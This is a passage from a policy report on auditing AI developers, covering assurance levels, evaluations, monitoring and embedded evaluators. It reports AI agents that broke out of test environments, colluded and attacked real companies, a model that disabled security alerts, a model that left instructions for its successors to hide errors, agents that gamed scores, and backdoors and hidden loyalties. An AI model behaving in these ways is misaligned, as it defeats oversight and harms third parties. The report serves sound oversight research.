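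Repeating a weak audit helps only if each repetition has an independent chance of catching what the others missed. Ten audits, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, would lower the probability to about 3.7%, slightly higher than after one audit with a 70% chance. Ten runs of the same test with the same blind spot leave it at 9.1%. Volkswagen obtained certificates for one model year after another, and regulators learned almost nothing new about cheating from the later ones.

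Real audits also raise false alarms. If 5% of honest developers fail by mistake, a clean result is about as informative as before. A developer that passes has a 9.5% chance of concealing something under the weaker audit and a 3.4% chance under the stronger one. But the weaker audit would flag 10 developers that are concealing something and 45 that are not, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. The stronger audit would flag 70 that are and 45 that are not. With either audit, a regulator needs a second, more thorough check before it treats an alarm as proof.

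The starting probability of concealment matters as much as the audit, which is why the developer's grade comes first. Suppose a buyer will accept a 5% chance of concealment, and the audits raise no false alarms. If the starting probability is 10%, only the stronger audit is enough. If the developer's record puts the starting probability at 50%, a clean result from the stronger audit still leaves about a 23% chance of concealment. Lowering that to 5% would take an audit that catches concealment about 95% of the time.

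## Safeguards that depend on a willing developer

An honest developer can prevent a lot of harm with safety training, tests, monitoring and release rules, even though a hostile one can fake them. So it matters how well these methods work when the developer is honest.

### Training on human preferences

After its first stage of training, a language model predicts text. It has learned a great deal, some of it dangerous, but nobody has yet taught it what to refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one common way to teach it, and has three steps.

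First, the developer gives the model a request *x*, collects two answers, and asks a person to judge which is better under guidelines the developer wrote.

Second, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends on the gap between their scores:

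P(*y*₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Third, the developer adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without it, training would push the model towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

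The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that the starting model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions 20% of the time, and that people prefer the refusal 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of two points. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁴, or about 55, and the refusal rate rises to 93%. If the developer's guidelines instead tell people to prefer the instructions, the gap becomes minus two and the same procedure cuts refusals to about 0.5%. These numbers are invented and real training only approximates this solution, but RLHF serves a harmful aim as readily as a good one, because the reward *r* encodes whatever the developer asked for.

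The same is true when an AI system gives the feedback instead of people. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods in which an AI generates feedback from a set of written principles, and the developer usually writes those too. The Forum also notes that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities in place. A model that refuses a direct request may therefore comply when someone rephrases the request or breaks it into steps.

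### How well training can work

Within these limits, training can correct a lot. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, tested whether AI agents could find corrective training methods on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

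Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents because the people could not try out and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

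The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, two runs with the complete setup closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In a separate trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

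The agents improved whatever the tests measured, and people chose the tests. A developer that chose to reward deception could presumably use the same loop to get more of it, although Chen and colleagues did not try this. They warn that the method does not help with failures that nobody can measure yet.

The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A dishonest company could use the same trick, but these researchers wanted to know about it and had set up monitors to detect it.

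### Testing for danger

Dangerous-capability evaluations correct a developer's mistaken belief that its model cannot do something harmful. Testers give the model hard tasks in areas such as biological weapons and help it do as well as it can. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's documentation of one such test, in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

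Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that he could not tell what score would have crossed the threshold. He disputed Anthropic's separate decision about how much the model speeds up AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI research inside the company was going about 1.9 times as fast with AI's help. METR's estimate was for a different internal model with similar ability.

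Testing leaves even a well-intentioned developer room for judgement, which a developer that does not want to find that its model has reached a threshold can exploit. It can give the model too few attempts, stop testing when the model first fails, or decide afterwards that the threshold was higher, and any of these choices can pass for a scientific decision.

Other tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* set out recommendations for such tests based on the company's experience. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, one concern is the habit of scoring models by how often they refuse. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a high score but leave a person in crisis without help.

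Tests that consist of a single message can also miss a user's harmful purpose. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the purpose. Anthropic recommends having a second AI play the user and adapt to the model's answers, and failing the model if it gives even one inappropriate response.

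Figures from Cisco give some idea of how much single-message tests understate the danger, which the recommendations do not measure. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, and xAI all fail on type of attack* reports that Cisco attacked 15 commercial models. Depending on the model, its attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with one message and 8% to 88% of the time over several.

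Scoring can go wrong too. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that these can overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models from their own company. A judge might pass an answer because it includes a safety warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. The model being tested may also recognise questions that were in its training data.

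Advice that helps an honest developer improve its tests can also show a dishonest one how to get a good score, by sending single messages, reusing old questions and appointing a lenient judge. Outsiders who see only the score can still ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, the two questions that *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends for any experiment. A 99% refusal rate supports a claim only about refusals of the tested requests, sent in the way the developer sent them.

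Red-teaming finds routes to harm that a fixed test leaves out, because the tester can change tactics after each failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that do this with large amounts of computing power, altering the task until the model misbehaves. The agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI says it turns such findings into permanent tests. A developer that did not want to find problems could give the red team only a week or keep it away from awkward subjects.

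### Monitoring and internal audit

Another weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI compared how models behaved in tests and in real use. To its surprise, models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings *more* often in real use. Test scores were still useful for ranking models. The result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one company's study of its own models.

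Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it covers models doing real work. OpenAI uses automated monitors to flag suspicious behaviour during training and when its staff use the models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the office chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because they arrived on Slack. A test designer would probably not have thought of that. However, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

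Monitoring also depends on the developer to record the activity, keep the records and act on the alerts. A developer that wants to hide a project can exempt it from monitoring, and its records of everything else will still look flawless.

Internal audit is meant to catch this sort of gap. An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board, rather than to the managers responsible for those controls. Listed companies and banks have long had such teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers covered how the company as a whole was run, and set out what an internal team could examine.

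An auditor could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves. These audits are the most direct, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. An auditor could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, or how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety committee. Decision procedures change more slowly, so findings about them last longer.

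Internal audit has an advantage over the other safeguards in this group because it can expose dishonesty lower down in the company. If a product manager hides a failed test from the board, an internal auditor with full access may find it. But the board approves the audit plan, so it can leave out questions it does not want answered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or a similar body. This helps directors who want to know what is going on, but it gives little assurance to outsiders who distrust the directors.

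### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A company that first discusses a dangerous test result in the week of a launch will be tempted to explain it away, so it decides in advance how it would respond. Engineers can also use the framework to see which protections to start building before they are needed.

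Publishing a framework lets outsiders hold the company to it, but the company interprets the framework and can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A company that never meant to follow its framework loses little by publishing it.

Outside review of the resulting reports can be thin. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published under its framework in August, Anthropic claims that the "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". This may well be true, but if the company's leaders had engineered a harmful model, they would presumably have made the same claim. METR reviewed the section containing the claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or black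 out any part of the review. Anthropic blacked out nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Reviewers working on these terms can find weak reasoning but have almost no chance of finding a false fact, because they see no evidence except the company's own account.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

The most serious known failures of 2026 happened during safety testing, and the developers do not appear to have wanted them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

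METR's separate investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had assumed in July that the system was trying to get the answers to its test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. In both explanations the agents were seeking a good score, and neither suggests that anyone at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company.

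After this news, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which came from six of the runs. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm it worked with on the tests.

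IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it had switched them off for the tests, which is standard practice when measuring hacking ability.

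Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In early press coverage, Nolan (2026) wrote instead that the models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic is describing its own mistake, so its account deserves some caution, but the mistake is embarrassing enough to be believable.

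The same assessment, from September, added a fourth incident, another break-in, which happened in a test run from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed this run and some others, and the company found them in August while preparing records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic seems to have searched its own records better because it expected an outsider to read them.

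### Why audits for deception would not have prevented them

Even if every developer were honest, the tests would still have run with the safeguards off and the connection open, and the models would still have attacked real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the attacks to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure calls for better engineering of test environments, and the faults in the models call for better training of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company has since stopped many tests that give models internet access, at least for now, and watches some of the remaining ones in real time.

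Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors helped write, say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Their work grew out of a meeting in May, so they were probably not thinking of the July break-ins, but the point applies at least to the tests that Anthropic believed were offline.

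An audit designed to detect lying checks whether a company's statements match what it knows. In Anthropic's case, they seem to have matched. If an auditor had asked before July whether the tests were isolated from the internet, the staff would have said yes and believed it. Interviews under oath, searches of private messages and whistleblower protections would all have supported the same wrong answer.

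Reading a sample of the records would probably have failed too. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six.

Putting someone else in charge of the tests does not help by itself either. The same outside partner had built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no reason to flatter Anthropic, reported a separate case in August from tests it was running itself. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

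An auditor could have caught the open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. This check takes minutes and works equally well whether the developer is lying or mistaken. A regulator should therefore ask auditors to test the equipment as well as assess the company's honesty.

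## Third-party audits, from company statements to checks for deception

Audits differ mainly in how much access the auditor gets, and even a quick check of a developer's equipment requires the developer to let the auditor in. Some auditors study one model from the outside for a few weeks and rely on the company's statements for the rest. The strictest proposed audits would let auditors open any file and question anyone for years.

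### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues defined their four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. In the table below, black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds its weights and internal computations, and grey-box access falls between the two. Each level includes the access given at the lower levels. The last column is this report's own attempt to match their levels to the five grades of trust, and other readers might draw the lines differently.

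| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it misses | Least trustworthy developer it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, black-box, in several versions; written statements by staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Candid and competent |
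| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems, grey-box; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; test results picked because they look good | Whatever was not sampled; long-running concealment; undeclared training | Selective, in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, white-box; training data; detailed logs; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring; tampered chips | Deceptive on particular points |
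| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Hostile |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, spends some time trying to get around the safeguards, reads the documents it receives and interviews a few key people. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. It may catch a careless developer's worst mistakes but would miss most ordinary ones.

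An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. It also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the company ran a test a dozen times and published only the best result, the auditor has a fair chance of finding out, provided the test is in the sample. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it. It can easily spot an omitted result when the logs are complete, but this is much harder if someone has deleted the run.

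At AAL-3 the auditor follows major decisions about training and release as they happen, and the company cannot put any area off limits. The audit works only if the monitoring equipment functions as intended and at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who believed the company would take any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, which is why AAL-4 is the level for hostile developers in the table.

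AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, technicians destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and other specialists attack the verification system. AAL-4 could be used to check compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not lying. That may be sensible where a mistaken audit would do little harm, since the higher levels cost much more. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where the risks are greater or the company has strong incentives to cut corners, and both conditions arguably apply to the leading developers.

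However, the higher levels were not yet available in January 2026. The paper said then that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, but that AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though the paper called both dates uncertain. Some of its 48 authors worked for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. Their doubts about the top levels run against that interest, although the paper also asks for money to resolve those doubts.

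Since then, access has improved most clearly, as outsiders have begun to work inside the developers. The equipment needed for the top levels has not obviously advanced as fast. None of the terms described below includes full compute accounting.

### Why access decides the result

Accurate tests of a finished model can still mislead. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find the main product safe while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor has treated one part as representative of the whole. The same thing happens if the company loosens a filter a week after the audit, or protects its public product well but leaves its training systems vulnerable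 to theft.

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which is another reason to give auditors deeper access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because such a model might behave well only during the test. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use was more reassuring, but an auditor with black-box access cannot tell whether the next model is an exception.

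Training records help auditors check for deception. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's published finding that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing the finished model might never have created the conditions in which it did this, but an auditor with the training logs could have searched for the instructions. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, could then have shown roughly when the behaviour began, and the record of rewards might have shown why.

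Training data can also show whether a model's good test result is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. A model may pass because it accepts being shut down or because the developer trained it to pass that test. Its answers would be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to see what went into the training.

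Employees can tell an auditor which records to ask for, but it matters a great deal who picks the employees. Suppose that 5 of a developer's 200 researchers know about a hidden problem. An auditor who interviews 20 of the 200 at random has about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, the chance can be zero. (The numbers are invented, and a researcher who knows about the problem might not mention it.)

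The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would have relied on poorer records if it had ended on schedule. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that OpenAI left the gaps on purpose, and METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually received.

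Access is also of limited use without enough people to read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the same researchers had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident.

### Embedded evaluators

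An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to admit such evaluators to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would too. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

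OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

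Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October it also gave a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security firms, most of them positive. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs was more critical, pointing out that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people may find real problems in the areas they examine, but a clean report from them is little evidence that the other areas are free of problems.

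On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The company also intends to have METR assess its monitors, but the scope of that work was still under discussion.
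- Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses them to decide on a release.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models. But UA.News reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical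 difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something damaging to report would have good reason to stay away, especially because OpenAI had dismissed two researchers in October. The two believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which the company disputed.

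The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An interview is supposed to check the company's representations, but under this rule an interview finding can reach the public as another representation. One benefit of the rule is that if OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A regulator should look for those refusals first, because they show where an outsider heard something the company would not confirm. A refusal may still have an innocent explanation, such as an employee who was mistaken.

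#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that this access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR's October proposal. METR had written there that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

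OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of the programme's usefulness, but it does not answer the complaint about the promise, because an employee does not need approval for each colleague they talk to.

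Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He seems to be right, judging by the terms published so far. The pledge that was not yet due in September now counts as partly kept in the record of OpenAI's promises.

#### Where the programme stands on the scale

Apollo's assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and technical access. The team has months, works from training records as well as the finished model, and can run its own tests. METR's assessment resembles AAL-2 in similar ways, and METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. But both assessments cover a narrow set of questions, while an AAL-2 audit also examines how the company makes decisions. For OpenAI as a whole, the programme is closer to AAL-1. Transluce's work could raise this level in 2027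 if Transluce gets to see how test results influence releases.

Goodfire's project is harder to place on the scale. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make the models safer without giving outsiders much assurance.

The programme is well short of AAL-3, which requires auditors to have authority to examine any system or decision, to interview all relevant staff and to be paid by someone other than the developer. An AAL-3 oversight body also receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. OpenAI has part of this arrangement. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full reports and can talk directly to the assessors. This would help if managers were misleading the board, but an outsider who distrusts the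 board would still need someone independent of it to read the full reports.

The programme also assumes that the company is cooperating. Most of its questions concern deception by a model, which OpenAI presumably wants to catch. Clean reports from Apollo and METR would be decent evidence that the company is not careless, weaker evidence that it is not selective, and almost no evidence that it is not hostile. A developer that had trained a concealed objective into one model could agree to an assessment of a different one.

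### Independence: who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Paying auditors more for favourable findings would compromise them, so payment should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. In other industries, revenue from one client often counts as a threat to independence once it reaches 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below these thresholds because there are so few large developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

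In OpenAI's first phase, the company pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing credits, according to Infobae. Faculty's ties to Anthropic are more awkward. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent. An open letter from evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that standards for funding are not yet settled, and it is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

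Evaluators can also set limits on themselves. Apollo Research does not let anyone evaluate an organisation in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Neither rule helps if the fee for an evaluation influences Apollo itself.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer, because it needs to be invited back. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting and redacting their report. Reuters reports that they edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Even a report from unpaid reviewers with good reputations may therefore be somewhat softened in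 tone.

Letting developers choose their auditors makes this worse, since they can pick whoever asks for the least. Standard terms of engagement would make that harder, but under the November agreements each of OpenAI's four assessors has different access. Apollo Research also argues for making outside assessment of training runs the norm, because outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming, a skill no developer needs for its products, and spread the cost over several companies. A one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer wouldn't allow this, and the developers most in need of checking are the least likely to volunteer.

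The hardest bargaining has been over publication. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text and redacts only confidential information.

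Companies have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could take them to a rival, and details that help to judge a model's risk are often trade secrets. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but could discourage candid interviews. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements.

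Readers need to know when material has been removed from an audit report so they can discount it by a sensible amount. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and The Straits Times reports that they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo's terms are better in this respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

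### What the law requires

The September pledges and the November agreements were voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of the Accord's four safety measures, but Reuters notes that the one-page document does not specify how to conduct reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. The agreements may well support those commitments, but an AAL-1 audit in which the company chose everything the auditor saw would probably do so too.

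A federal audit requirement did not look close. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that there was no federal push for regulation, and that Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Illinois has taken up the question with SB 315, and California with a registry of auditors. An audit requirement does little if the law leaves access to negotiation, because a developer can then meet it with the shallowest audit available. A registry can help buyers find a qualified auditor, but the developer can still show that auditor very little.

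Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. Auditors now have little to lose by pleasing their clients, but this body could withdraw their accreditation.

A large buyer or insurer can require much of this by contract without waiting for a law. The contract can specify the assurance level and require the audit report to list what the auditor asked to see and did not get, with the developer's reasons. It can also require a new audit after a major change to the system, since a report on an earlier version may not describe the one the buyer is using.

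## Searching a model for objectives its developer concealed

Even a careful audit of the right version of a model can miss a concealed objective. Looking for one is different from looking for an accidental fault, because the people who know about the objective do not want the examiner to find it.

A developer usually wants to know about an accidental fault, so its engineers have reason to answer questions, hand over training data and search their own records, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. Testers may also find the fault by chance, because nobody chose where it would appear. If the developer planted the behaviour, its engineers may stay silent or mislead the examiner. Because researchers publish many of the standard tests, the engineers can also make sure the model passes them before anyone outside sees it. Volkswagen's engineers had the same advantage with the published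 emissions test.

### Bias, triggers and hidden loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three kinds of hidden behaviour. They write mostly about spies and disloyal employees who tamper with an honest company's model, but a company could also plant any of the three in its own model.

The simplest kind of concealed objective is systematic bias, where the model leans the same way whenever a subject comes up, for example by favouring the Chinese Communist Party's position on disputed questions. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind because an examiner can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be, so a finding of bias can easily become a political argument.

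Triggered behaviour, often called a backdoor, appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue. A coding assistant might write sound code for most customers and insecure code for a government department. A military drone might work normally until it detects a certain marking, then fail to engage the target. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that such backdoors were already feasible. Ordinary testing can easily miss them because the tests may never include the cue.

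The third kind is loyalty to a hidden principal, a person or organisation whose interests the model secretly serves. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would look for ways to help its principal in many situations, without needing a cue, and would adapt to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. They thought current models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do it, but expected that this could change soon. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors. This suggests that models may be developing parts of the ability, although it does not show loyalty to anyone.

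### Blind searches with a known answer

Researchers can run an auditing game to measure how well examiners find hidden objectives. One team trains a model to behave in a certain way and keeps the details secret. A second team searches the model, and the researchers then compare its findings with what the first team trained the model to do.

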